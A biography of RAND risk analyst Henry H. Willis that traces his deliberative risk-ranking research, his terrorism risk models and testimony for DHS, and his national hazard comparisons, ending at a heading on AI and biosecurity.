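# Henry H. Willis: a professional biography, from Carnegie Mellon risk analysis to RAND

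## Engineering training and the Carnegie Mellon method for ranking risks

Henry H. Willis is an American risk analyst at RAND, a nonprofit research institute. He leads research on biological risk at RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) and is a professor at RAND's graduate school. Before that he spent about two decades on homeland security, much of it in work for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

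Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong, how likely it is, what would follow, and what to do about it. For a waterworks that stores chlorine gas to disinfect its supply, an analyst would list the ways a tank could leak, estimate how often each leak might happen and how many people downwind would breathe the gas, and then compare the cost of a stronger tank with the cost of another disinfectant. Leak rates and casualties are mostly matters of fact, though the data may be poor. Choosing between the tank and the disinfectant also requires a judgment about how much an illness, a death or a poisoned stretch of river should count. Such judgments matter even more when someone must decide whether to spend money on the chlorine tank or on a very different risk, such as a flood or an oil spill. Willis did his first research on comparisons of that sort.

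### Before RAND

Willis came to risk analysis from engineering. According to his RAND biography, *Henry H. Willis*, he earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania, a master's in environmental engineering at the University of Cincinnati and a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. He also designed infrastructure as a water and wastewater engineer and evaluated programs at the White House Office of Management and Budget. RAND traces his homeland security work to those two jobs. The biography gives no dates for the jobs or degrees, so it is unclear how the jobs fit around his studies.

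*Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) cites his Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis, *Ecological Risk Perception and Ranking*, as a 2002 work. By the time the article came out, he was at RAND's Pittsburgh office. RAND's list of his publications has one item from 2002, on the vulnerability of adolescents, and then seven from 2004, including papers on container shipping security and unexploded ordnance on Army land. He probably moved to RAND between those years.

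### How the ranking method works

The thesis was part of a larger project. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a comparison of the environmental problems it was responsible for, and dozens of states and localities later made their own. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) criticized most of these exercises because the organizers described risks in widely varying terms, their materials did not help people compare risks on every important feature, and nobody had checked whether the rankings were valid or reproducible.

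That hardly matters for a public meeting, but it matters a good deal if a regulator means to act on the list. The Carnegie Mellon researchers made this point in the abstract of *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, an EPA grant they held from December 1999 to December 2001. Willis was not one of the grant's three investigators and did not co-write the 2001 paper that set out the method. His part was to extend it to ecological harm, and EPA's *Selected Publications Details for Grant Number R827920* includes two of his articles among the project's results.

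The researchers first list the hazards. They must decide whether to count air pollution as one hazard or several (power plants, factories, ships). Splitting a large hazard into small ones can push each piece down the ranking. Long lists confuse people, so panels have usually ranked between 6 and 14 hazards. The researchers then choose the attributes, which are features on which people can compare hazards, such as deaths per year, harm to habitats, or how well scientists understand the effects.

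Experts next write a summary sheet for each hazard, using the same attributes and layout each time. The standard sheet is four pages long. The first page has a short description and a table of attribute values, and the rest explains how the harm occurs, who is exposed and what people already do about it. In EPA's *2000 Progress Report* (2000), the team called this stage "very labor intensive" because each sheet needs its own research and then close review.

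Laypeople first take part at this stage. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards by overall concern, which the researchers call holistic ranking. Participants also say how important each attribute is to them, and the researchers use those answers to compute the ranking that the stated priorities imply. A participant who sees a difference between the two rankings can revise the holistic one or decide that the stated priorities were off. The researchers did not treat either ranking as the right answer. A small group then discusses the hazards and agrees on a joint ranking. Finally, each member ranks the hazards individually again and may depart from the group's ranking.

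To see what the weights do, suppose that truck traffic in a made-up county kills 8 people a year and damages 50 hectares of habitat, while farm runoff kills 2 people and damages 450 hectares. To put deaths and hectares on one scale, let 10 deaths a year and 500 hectares each count as 100 points. A hazard's score is its death points times the weight on deaths, plus its habitat points times the weight on habitat, where the two weights add up to 1.

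| Hazard | Death points | Habitat points | Score with weights 0.7 (deaths) and 0.3 (habitat) | Score with weights 0.4 (deaths) and 0.6 (habitat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck traffic | 80 | 10 | 59 | 38 |
| Farm runoff | 20 | 90 | 41 | 62 |

Two people can agree on every fact about both hazards and still rank them differently. One who gives deaths a weight of 0.7 ranks the trucks first, and one who gives them 0.4 ranks the runoff first. The order flips when that weight passes 4/7, or about 0.57.

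The ranking also depends on the scale. If 100 points represents 20 deaths instead of 10 deaths, the trucks drop to 40 death points and the runoff to 10. With the weights back at 0.7 and 0.3, the trucks score 31 and the runoff 34, so the order has changed although nobody's stated priorities have. A weight means little apart from the range it applies to, and people filling in a form may not keep that range in mind. This is a good reason to compare the computed ranking with the one a person makes by looking at whole hazards.

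### What makes an ecological hazard seem risky

The team first tried the method on a fictional Centerville Middle School, with 22 risks to the pupils' health and safety. Because a school has few forests or fisheries, the researchers invented a Midwestern county around it for ranking ecological risks. They also needed attributes suited to those risks.

Willis and colleagues assembled 39 attributes from lists of what ecologists, conservation managers and psychologists considered important. That was far too many for a summary sheet, so they set out to learn which attributes people treated as related. They recruited 125 people, 71 of them residents of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and 54 of them Carnegie Mellon students and staff, to rate 83 hazards ranging from clear-cutting forests to cross-country skiing. Because nobody could have rated every hazard on every attribute, the researchers divided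 the scales among six versions of the questionnaire. Each participant still had to make 664 ratings.

They averaged the ratings across people and applied factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions that explain many correlated ratings. For instance, hazards rated as destroying a lot of habitat also tended to be rated as threatening many species, so a single dimension of ecological impact can cover both. Six factors accounted for 78 percent of the variance in the attribute ratings: ecological impacts, human impacts, human benefits, aesthetic impacts, scientific understanding and controllability.

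The same six factors explained 94 percent of the variance in how risky the hazards seemed overall. Human impacts had the largest coefficient (0.57, against 0.38 for ecological impacts). For judgments of ecological risk alone, ecological impacts had the larger coefficient (0.56, against 0.26 for human impacts). Human impacts still counted in these judgments, even though participants were told to leave out human health and safety. Participants may not have managed to do so, or the effect may have arisen because some ratings, such as severity and catastrophic potential, belonged to both factors.

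This kind of model fits averaged judgments better than it fits a typical individual's. In a second study, 30 people each rated 34 hazards on 17 attributes, so the researchers could analyze each participant separately. Three factors explained 81 percent of the variance in average judgments of overall risk. For individual participants, the share explained averaged 62 percent and ranged from 22 to 87 percent.

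Critics of such surveys had reported much lower figures, between 20 and 29 percent. Willis and his colleagues pointed out that the critics had both stopped averaging and switched from comparing hazards to asking why one person finds a hazard such as nuclear waste riskier than another person does. When Willis and his coauthors analyzed their own data that way, their figure dropped to 48 percent. Differences between people are useful for tailoring a message to different audiences, but a panel ranking hazards needs to know why one hazard worries people more than another, so the 62 percent figure is the relevant one for its work.

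The study supports using one common set of attributes for everyone, with some reservations. For 22 of the 30 participants, greater ecological impact went with a significantly higher judgment of ecological risk, but the strength of this relationship varied a lot from person to person. The researchers also conceded that the factors may partly reflect the wording of the scales, since people tend to give similar answers to questions that mean similar things.

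### Twenty-three people and ten hazards

The test of the extended method was published a year before the survey, although work on the survey began first. In *Ecological Risk Ranking*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004) had 23 laypeople rank 10 health, safety and environmental hazards in the fictional county over three sessions. The participants worked from sheets that described each hazard on 20 attributes.

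The holistic and computed rankings were reasonably consistent for both individuals and groups. Participants said they were satisfied with the procedure and the results and would support using the method for real decisions. They generally gave more importance to health and safety than to the environment, but the rankings of the two sets of attributes overlapped, so a sheet that listed only deaths and illnesses would have left out information they wanted to use.

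Agreement also grew during the exercise. The average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.39 at the start to 0.87 at the end, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Willis and colleagues suggested that the materials and discussion had perhaps corrected misconceptions and helped people clarify their values.

Pressure to conform would produce the same rise, and there is some evidence of it. In a regression that predicted each person's final ranking, the group's ranking had a coefficient of 0.84 and the person's own first ranking only 0.17. The group's coefficient was higher than in four other applications of the method. But participants rated the group discussion as their best source of knowledge about the hazards (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6), ahead of the exercise with the attributes (3.8), and learning from a discussion should also bring people closer to the group. These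 figures don't show whether participants learned from the group or deferred to it, though the final individual ranking did allow dissenters to depart from the group's ranking.

### Whom a small panel can speak for

Twenty-three people are too few to represent a county, let alone a country. If 60 percent of a random sample of that size ranked one hazard above another, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. The actual uncertainty is larger, because people who have discussed the hazards together no longer give independent answers.

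The survey samples were not random either, so the results should not be taken as a national ranking of fears. Willis and colleagues wrote that their "convenience samples" could not count as representative of the general population. The 30 people in the second study came through two school-parent organizations and a church group, and 43 percent had graduate degrees.

Small panels can still test whether two ways of ranking give similar answers and whether new participants with comparable materials behave like earlier ones. The record on these tests is fairly good. The county results were in line with those from the school, where 218 risk managers had taken part in one evaluation. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) covers a trial in China, in which five groups of eight or nine people ranked 10 environmental hazards taken from one city's regulatory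 programs. Agreement rose there as well, from an average correlation of 0.29 to 0.70. The Carnegie Mellon researchers had compared their panels to juries. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a jury's verdict carries weight because the jurors have heard the evidence, not because it measures public opinion. But the grant abstract called for representative groups, which is a harder standard, and these studies did not meet it.

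Willis returned to the problem after applying the method to homeland security hazards. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), he and a coauthor compared a deliberating panel's rankings with those from RAND's American Life Panel, a nationally representative survey whose respondents relied on quicker, more intuitive judgment. They found that the deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. This supports deliberation, but the two exercises differed in both participants and procedure, so some of the gap may come from who took part. A better test would draw one random sample of the public and have half of it deliberate while the other half answers without preparation.

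## Putting a number on terrorism risk

After his early RAND papers on ordnance and container shipping, Willis studied the protective equipment that emergency crews need at collapsed buildings. In 2005 he took on the broader problem of how to decide how much terrorism risk each city faced. DHS was giving cities money for protection against terrorism, and there was no agreed way to do this.

In fiscal year 2004 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave $675 million to 50 urban areas through its Urban Areas Security Initiative. DHS did not publish the details of its formula, but population reportedly counted more than infrastructure, which counted more than threat. Critics said DHS did not allocate the money according to risk. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005) pointed out that some people in this dispute used "risk" to mean the chance that terrorists would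 target a city, some the weakness of its infrastructure, and others the number of people who might die.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The authors combined all three in one definition. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a particular target in a particular way within a set period, such as the yearly chance of a radiological attack on a city's football stadium. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage if it happens. A car bomb is more likely to do serious damage at an ordinary hotel than at a fortified military base. Consequence is the average damage from an attack that succeeds. Risk is the product of the three:

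Risk = P(attack) × P(damage, if attacked) × average damage, if the attack succeeds

When the period is a year, the result is the expected annual consequences. An analyst can add these up for all the targets and types of attack in a city, as long as the risks are independent. They sometimes aren't, since a nuclear explosion would also destroy nearby targets. Deaths, injuries and property losses need separate totals, because combining them requires weighting each one, as in risk ranking.

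To see why all three parts matter, take two invented cities with one target each.

| Target | Yearly chance of attack | Chance that an attack does damage | Deaths if it does | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium in the port city | 0.001 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Station in the inland city | 0.02 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.0 |

A planner who looks only at possible consequences ranks the port city first, by 20 to 1, while one who looks at expected annual consequences ranks the inland city first, by 5 to 1. The second ranking depends on a threat estimate that could easily be wrong. If the yearly chance of an attack on the stadium is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, the two cities have the same expected annual consequences.

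An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A city might reasonably care more about a small chance of 2,000 deaths than about the same expected number spread over smaller attacks. Willis and his coauthors acknowledged that expected values can mislead for rare, extreme events, but used them anyway, partly for simplicity and partly because estimates of the extremes depend heavily on assumptions.

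### Hedging against a wrong model

Threat is the hardest of the three to estimate, because experts disagree about what terrorists want and can do. The authors treated this as a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot give, or cannot agree on, meaningful probabilities. They compared the problem to investing, where someone who doesn't completely trust a model of the stock market should spread their money instead of buying only the stocks it favors. Similarly, they wanted an estimate of each city's risk that would avoid the worst errors across many possible futures, even if it was not the best for any one of them.

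They tried this with a model from Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a company that estimates catastrophe losses for insurers. RMS was a partner in the RAND center that produced the report, although RAND funded the study from its own research program. The model covered 37 types of attack, and RMS's experts supplied three outlooks on the threat: standard, reduced and enhanced. In Jersey City, for example, expected deaths ranged from 0.004 a year under the reduced outlook to 5 under the enhanced one.

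The researchers then looked for a single set of city shares, adding up to 100 percent, that fitted all three outlooks. They summed the squared errors but counted only underestimates, because they had decided that underestimating a city's risk was worse than overestimating it. If an outlook gave a city 60 percent of the risk, an estimate of 50 percent added to the total error, but an estimate of 70 percent did not.

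In the resulting estimate, New York had 67 percent of the risk and Chicago had 11 percent. New York had received about 7 percent of the actual grants. If DHS had divided the grants exactly according to these risk shares, 32 of the 47 areas in the analysis would have split less than $70,000.

The shares at the bottom of the list don't mean much. Pittsburgh, where Willis worked, came last, below Albany, even though expected deaths under the model's standard outlook were about 100 times as high in Pittsburgh as in Albany. The method concentrates on the big cities, where the errors are largest, and the tiny shares left for the others are probably by-products of the calculation.

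The authors did not propose paying out grants this way. Money does the most good where each dollar reduces risk the most, which could be Des Moines even if New York faces more risk. Nobody had the data to work out where that was, so they called allocation by risk the "next best approach".

The researchers also tested simpler indicators by letting each city's "true" risk vary randomly around the RMS estimate by a factor of up to 100. Population did little better than random shares. Population multiplied by population density did much better and came close to the researchers' own estimate. This test favored their estimate because they had built it from the same RMS figures, so they ran a second test that started from density-weighted population instead. In that test, density-weighted population did as well as their estimate or better. The case against using population alone is stronger because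 it held up in both tests, but the researchers had no independent model of terrorism to check either result against.

### Testimony to Congress

Willis presented this work to a House homeland security subcommittee on November 17, 2005. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Terrorism Risk Assessment at the Department of Homeland Security* (2007), shows how basic the problems still were. Zoe Lofgren, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that the department's list of critical assets included a miniature golf course in her district.

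Willis credited officials with progress since 2001. He said they had started with crude indicators such as population, moved on to reducing vulnerabilities, and were beginning to base decisions on risk under Secretary Michael Chertoff. The next step, he said, was to ask how much each program reduced risk and at what cost.

Among his five recommendations, he said the government should define terrorism risk consistently, using measures such as expected annual consequences. He also said its estimates should hold up across credible models, expert opinions and views about which losses matter most. He recommended models built from specific attack scenarios, because a population count cannot show how risk changes when a threat changes or a building gets better protection.

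His fourth recommendation was to match the analysis to the decision. Rough national estimates are enough for dividing up grants that seldom change, while designing a particular defense requires detailed bottom-up analysis. Finally, he wanted the government to connect risk estimates to cost-effective spending. Independent reviewers would check every year whether programs had reduced risk, and a separate assessment would describe what each program contributed to the country's defenses.

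This last proposal was the most important, since even a perfect ranking of cities cannot show whether last year's grants made them safer. It was also the hardest to carry out, because large attacks are so rare that several years without one prove very little about a program.

In July 2006 Willis submitted further written testimony, *Analyzing Terrorism Risk*, to the same subcommittee and to a subcommittee of the House Financial Services Committee. In his June 2008 statement, which RAND published as *Challenges of Applying Risk Management to Terrorism Security Policy*, he put more emphasis on the limits of the method. He wrote that no single model could answer all of the department's questions and that its agencies should develop their own methods. He also argued for judging security measures as portfolios, because border defenses work in layers and the value of one layer depends on the others.

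In his 2008 statement, Willis also returned to the theme of his Carnegie Mellon research, calling the idea of a purely actuarial risk assessment "largely a myth". People react differently to 20 deaths from anthrax in one city than to 20 deaths in car crashes across the country, and he thought the public should openly discuss how much that difference ought to count. He had made a similar point about values in his 2005 testimony, but in 2008 he made an open public debate about tradeoffs one of his three formal recommendations.

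### What a border rule would have to achieve

Federal agencies normally have to compare the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation. For a security rule the costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefit is the damage from attacks that never happen. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, got around this with a break-even analysis. They calculated how much a rule would have to reduce terrorism risk to be worth its cost:

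Required risk reduction = yearly cost of the rule ÷ expected yearly loss without it

They applied this to the land-border part of the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, which would require US citizens to show a passport or another approved document when entering from Canada, Mexico or the Caribbean. The border agency's preferred version would cost about $360 million a year, including the price of documents, the value of trips people would give up, and government spending.

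They again used the RMS model to estimate the expected loss. Its standard estimate was 450 deaths and $1.3 billion in property damage a year, plus injuries. Valuing each death at $3 million adds about $1.35 billion, which brings the total to roughly $2.7 billion. Valuing each death at $6 million and injuries more highly raises the total to $5.2 billion. The rule therefore had to cut terrorism risk by 13 percent at the lower loss and 7 percent at the higher one. When the researchers also halved and doubled the level of risk and tried other ways of valuing casualties, the required reduction ranged from 3.5 to 35 percent.

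A range that wide is still useful because an official who thinks better documents could prevent one attack in five can see which assumptions would justify the rule. But the calculation depends on the baseline of 450 deaths a year, which is equivalent to an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 every six or seven years. If the true expected loss were a tenth of the $2.7 billion estimate, the rule would cost more than all the terrorism damage it could prevent.

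There were also errors in the other direction. Because RMS had designed the model for insurers, it left out government property, casualties among non-workers, and indirect economic losses. The cost estimate may have missed some of the trade lost with Canada and Mexico.

Willis and LaTourrette published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2008 as *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, with the same main results. They noted that break-even analysis shows only what a rule needs to achieve. Estimating what it will achieve takes program evaluations, simulations or expert judgment, and they considered that research immature. They and Victoria Greenfield later produced conference proceedings on the problem, *Assessing the Benefits of U.S. Customs and Border Protection Regulatory Actions*.

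### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to this kind of analysis is that terrorists respond to defenses, so the threat to a target is not a fixed probability. Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a DHS-funded center on terrorism risk at the University of Southern California, raised this objection at the 2005 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security. He said that terrorists, unlike natural hazards and engineered systems, look for weak points and adjust when defenses change.

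The subcommittee's chairman, Rob Simmons, knew the problem from his time as an intelligence officer in Vietnam. His unit would predict an attack, the troops would prepare for it, and the enemy would notice and call it off. Then his own side would tell the unit it had been wrong again.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, applied the objection to the formula itself. The three parts depend on one another, and a formula that ignores this can rank targets in the wrong order and misdirect money. Cox preferred two-level models, in which the defender chooses a defense after working out the attacker's best response to each option.

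Suppose the inland city in the invented example protects its station well enough to cut the chance that an attack there does damage from 0.5 to 0.1. If the threat stays fixed, expected deaths in the two cities together fall from 1.2 a year to 0.4. But if half of the attacks planned for the station move to the stadium, the yearly chance of an attack on the stadium rises from 0.001 to 0.011. Combined expected deaths then rise to 2.3 a year, more than if the inland city had done nothing, even though that city is itself safer.

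Willis and his coauthors acknowledged in 2005 that terrorism was a "multisided game" and that their models did not explicitly deal with the interactions. In the border study, LaTourrette and Willis argued that a model covering many targets and types of attack can reflect a shift from one to another, whereas a study of one scenario may show a risk as eliminated when it has only moved. In 2008 Willis cited the Irish Republican Army's changes in technology and tactics in response to British security measures as a reason to doubt that the benefits of any defense would last.

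Adding up risk over all targets answers part of the objection because it can count attacks that shift to other targets, but someone still has to estimate how many will. The RMS model relied on expert judgment for the likelihood of different attacks, and LaTourrette and Willis did not model how terrorists would react to the border rule. Their 7 to 13 percent is the reduction needed after any such reaction.

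The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and Boeing tried to model the attacker directly rather than rely on a single uncertain probability of attack. Their tool simulates how terrorists choose, plan and carry out more than 60 types of attack on aviation. In *Modeling terrorism risk to the air transportation system*, Morral (2012) and seven RAND colleagues, including Willis, found that the tool had improved the agency's understanding of the risks. They also found that it depended on too many uncertain inputs and assumptions, many of them about how terrorists think, to be the only basis for major decisions.

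Von Winterfeldt did not see adaptation as a reason to give up on probabilities either. He coauthored *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which defended using them. Willis's approach works fairly well for a broad measure such as the border rule, because the break-even figure applies however the attackers respond. It is weaker for deciding which buildings to protect, where a shift between targets can reverse the answer. Break-even reasoning can still help there. In the two-city example, protecting the station reduces total deaths as long as fewer than about one in five of the attacks planned for it move to the stadium. A planner who cannot predict how many will move may still be able to judge whether the share is likely to exceed one in five.

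## Leading homeland security research and comparing national hazards

DHS has to prepare for hurricanes, epidemics and chemical spills as well as terrorism. From about 2010 Willis used the Carnegie Mellon ranking method to compare these dangers. During the same decade he also moved into management, running first a RAND research center and later parts of a division.

### Posts at RAND

Willis was director of the RAND Homeland Security and Defense Center by April 2013, when he testified at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. He still held that post in June 2016, according to the news item *Study finds new tool to measure homeland security risks* (2016). His RAND biography lists three more posts in the Homeland Security Research Division: director of the Strategy, Policy, and Operations program; director of the Infrastructure, Immigration, and Security Operations program; and deputy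 director of the division. RAND gives no dates for these. He probably held them after the center post, and the deputy directorship probably came last because it is the most senior.

The division runs the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), a federally funded research and development center, for DHS. Private organizations operate such centers under long-term government contracts, and their researchers usually get closer access to officials and sensitive data than ordinary contractors do. RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* describes the research as separate tasks that DHS and RAND take on by mutual consent. For instance, a DHS office that wants to know whether a grant formula measures the right things might agree on a task with RAND, which then puts together a team. A program director typically oversees a group of these projects,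 settles their scope with officials, finds the staff and is responsible for the quality of the work.

DHS is therefore both the customer and often the subject of the research. RAND can turn down a task, but it can't easily use DHS money to study something DHS doesn't want studied, and the department can keep some results from the public. Willis still published several findings that were awkward for DHS, including a ranking that put natural disasters ahead of terrorism. The department's influence is more likely to affect which questions researchers can study and which results the public can see than to slant the findings.

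Willis is also a professor of policy analysis at the RAND School of Public Policy, formerly the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Russell Lundberg, his coauthor on the hazard comparisons, was a doctoral student there and had earlier worked for the DHS inspector general. Willis chaired the committee for Lundberg's dissertation, *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013). He was also principal investigator of a CREATE project on the same subject, *Comparing Risks in the Homeland Security Mission Space*. CREATE is the University of Southern California center that von Winterfeldt had directed, and DHS funded the research through it.

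Outside RAND, Willis serves on the Science and Governance Committees of the Society for Risk Analysis and has sat on several National Academy of Sciences committees.

### Describing ten hazards on the same terms

In 2010 a National Academies panel advised DHS against comparing all its risks on a single numerical scale and suggested qualitative comparisons instead. Lundberg and Willis (2015) assembled the facts for such a comparison in *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*. They chose four natural hazards (earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes and pandemic influenza), four kinds of terrorism (nuclear detonations, explosive bombings, anthrax attacks and cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure) and two kinds of accident (toxic chemical releases and oil spills). They left out immigration and border security.

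They kept 17 of the 41 attributes in the literature. Twelve describe consequences, such as deaths, economic damage, psychological harm and disruption of government. The other five affect how people feel about a hazard, such as whether humans cause it and whether individuals can control their exposure.

The estimates came from 137 unclassified documents. For tornadoes, the researchers could average many years of records. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon, so for nuclear terrorism they combined expert opinion about the likelihood of an attack with data from the Second World War and computer models. They rounded every number to one significant digit, gave low and high bounds, and asked outside specialists to check the results.

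The bounds were often very wide, with some high estimates more than a thousand times the low ones. The ranges for average deaths per year overlapped in 26 of the 45 pairs of hazards, so the data alone could not show which hazard in those pairs was deadlier. Some of the published dollar figures also look wrong. The published average for bombings is $100 billion in damage a year, but the highest estimate for a single bombing is $40 billion. The figures for cyber-attacks have the same problem. The table may list billions where it should list millions.

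The largest hazards also do different kinds of harm. Influenza mostly harms health, earthquakes the economy, and hurricanes the functioning of society, so better data would not be enough to rank them.

### The workshops and the national survey

Lundberg and Willis presented these facts to 26 people at three workshops in Pittsburgh and the Los Angeles area in late 2012. The participants spent five to six hours on the Carnegie Mellon procedure. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 528 members of RAND's nationally representative American Life Panel, who saw a short description and a data table but did not deliberate.

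*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* covers this comparison, and RAND's slides, *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, give the numbers. In the table below, 1 marks the hazard of greatest concern, and the death estimates come from Lundberg and Willis.

| Hazard | Average deaths per year | Average rank, workshops | Average rank, survey |
|---|---|---|---|
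| Pandemic influenza | 4,000 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricanes | 40 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Earthquakes | 100 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Tornadoes | 40 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonations | 200 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist explosive bombings | 10 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Toxic chemical accidents | 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Oil spills | 1 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Anthrax attacks | 20 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Cyber-attacks | 0 | 9.2 | 5.0 |

The workshops put all four natural hazards first. In the survey, bombings came first and nuclear detonations second, and cyber-attacks rose from last place to fourth. (The workshop averages add up to 58.3, whereas ranks from 1 to 10 should add up to 55, so some of them are probably slightly off.)

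The workshop rankings also followed the facts on the sheets more closely than the survey ranking did. The correlation between the ranking and average deaths per year was 0.83 in the workshops and 0.35 in the survey. For average economic damage, it was 0.87 in the workshops and 0.14 in the survey. With only ten hazards, a correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, so the survey ranking had no clear connection with either attribute. Survey respondents who had been exposed to hurricanes ranked them about three places higher than other respondents did. Personal experience is a sensible basis for judging danger to oneself but a poor guide to national risk.

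This is decent evidence that deliberation makes people use the information they are given, but weaker evidence that the workshop ranking is the better one. The Carnegie Mellon procedure steers people toward the attributes, so a closer match with them partly shows that participants followed instructions.

Some of the 2.8-place difference on explosive bombings may also reflect the news rather than the lack of deliberation. The survey ran from May 6 to May 21, 2013, opening three weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing, while the workshops had taken place the previous year. Deliberation should reduce the bias of reacting to recent news, but a fair test would have run both exercises in the same month.

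There is also a dispute about whether greater concern over terrorism is a bias. Lundberg (2019), in *Addressing Terror in Homeland Security Policy*, argued that risk comparisons undervalue terrorism when they leave out fear, which is a large part of an attack's effect. The workshop sheets included psychological damage but listed it as low for bombings on a yearly average. An estimate of ten deaths a year does not include the loss to a city that shuts down for a day after a small attack.

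Workshop participants did not fully agree on their rankings. The average correlation between their final rankings was 0.77 in Pittsburgh and 0.54 in each of the other two sessions, compared with 0.87 in the earlier county study. Participants disagreed most about nuclear terrorism, which one group ranked first and another sixth, mainly because they disagreed about how likely it was. More deliberation would not necessarily resolve this, because the experts' estimates also differed widely.

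### A common set of facts for DHS planners

Congress requires DHS to review the country's homeland security strategy every four years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DHS had not used risk information to carry out its 2010 review and had documented the risk assessment behind its 2014 review too poorly for anyone to reproduce it. In 2016 DHS asked RAND for a method that would address these criticisms. Willis, Tighe and colleagues described the method in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018).

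They widened the comparison from 10 hazards to 28, adding floods, wildfires, crop diseases, drug trafficking and mass migration, among others. They also cut the attributes from 17 to 10, three of which describe uncertainty: how often the event happens, how predictable it is and how precise the estimates are. A planner can see when two hazards have similar expected losses but the estimate for one is very imprecise.

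The team used the ranking method's early steps, up to the summary sheets, so that officials would not argue about priorities merely because they disagreed about what "cyber-attack" means or how many people a flood kills. This still took a lot of judgment, because DHS could not fill all the gaps in its data and writing the summary sheets meant turning mixed evidence into ratings of low, medium or high.

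DHS had a large say in the work. A steering committee open to all its agencies and headquarters offices reviewed the choice of hazards. The team considered only dangers from outside the homeland security system, not those from its own structure, budgets or oversight. That limit is reasonable for comparing earthquakes with attacks, but it meant the team could not count a badly organized department as a risk. The completed summary sheets went into a restricted volume, so outsiders can check the method but not how the team applied it. DHS was to publish the main findings itself.

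Willis and colleagues did not present the assessment as a list of priorities. DHS still had to work out where its efforts were out of proportion to the risk and what would reduce the risk further.

### What DHS did with the advice

DHS has adopted some of Willis's recommendations, but it is hard to say how much of this was his doing because GAO and the National Academies were asking for similar things.

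Willis gave his fullest advice on planning in his April 26, 2013 testimony to a House subcommittee, published by RAND as *Strengthening Strategic Planning and Management at DHS*. He wanted DHS to share its analysis as a rule, submit it to independent review and make data available to outside researchers. He rejected the claim that this would endanger security, noting that defense analysts already had ways to review classified studies. He saw "some truth" in the worry that scrutiny makes officials afraid to try new ideas, but thought ideas that survived criticism would hold up better later. The 2018 assessment partly met this standard, since DHS allowed RAND to publish the method but not the completed sheets.

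Willis also told the subcommittee that the department's analytic offices suffered from high turnover and that budget pressure put them at risk of cuts. He proposed stable funding and a career path for analysts within DHS. This advice went somewhat against RAND's interests, since a department with more in-house analysts has less need to hire outside ones. He also asked Congress to simplify its oversight. DHS answered to 108 committees and subcommittees, about three times as many as the Defense Department, which had roughly ten times the budget.

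DHS did consider the ranking method itself. In *Augmenting the deliberative method for ranking risks*, Susel, Lasley and colleagues (2016) described how the department reached a consensus on which threats and hazards stood out, but objected that an ordinal ranking does not show how large the risks are. The ten-hazard study shows why a department dividing up a budget needs that information. Influenza and hurricanes ranked first and second, less than one place apart on average, although the estimated yearly deaths from influenza were 100 times as high.

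The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of DHS, now distributes the grants that Willis studied in 2005 partly by a formula that covers threat, vulnerability and consequence. In 2018 GAO urged FEMA to document the assumptions behind its risk model and get an external review. HSOAC published one in 2023, *Independent Review of the Homeland Security Grant Program Terrorism Risk Formula* (Mitch, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2023), with Willis as the last of six authors. The review questioned whether the number of military personnel in an area belonged in the consequence part of the formula. It also suggested that FEMA consider alternatives to an index, such as equal shares or an allocation based on each area's security capabilities.

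The formula included the three-part definition of risk but still relied on indexes rather than the models of specific attacks that Willis had recommended in 2005. FEMA changed its method for fiscal year 2023. The agency gave evolving threats as the reason in its *Fiscal Year 2023 SHSP/UASI Risk Methodology Updates*, which is not evidence that it was following RAND's advice.

In 2025 Willis addressed the department's own use of risk analysis in *Institutional Risk Analysis Maturity at the U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. Risk maturity is the extent to which an organization routinely uses risk analysis in its decisions. The strategy reviews that DHS is supposed to produce every four years suggest that it had not fully reached that point. The review after 2014's did not appear until 2023, and in May 2025 GAO's *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review* (2025) found that it was late and did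 not meet legal requirements. Some of the people DHS should have consulted told GAO that the department had not contacted them before drafting the report, or had not contacted them at all. GAO recommended that DHS document its procedures for the review. It had already asked for better documentation of the risk assessment after the 2014 review.

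## The 2024 global catastrophic risk assessment and the move to AI and biosecurity

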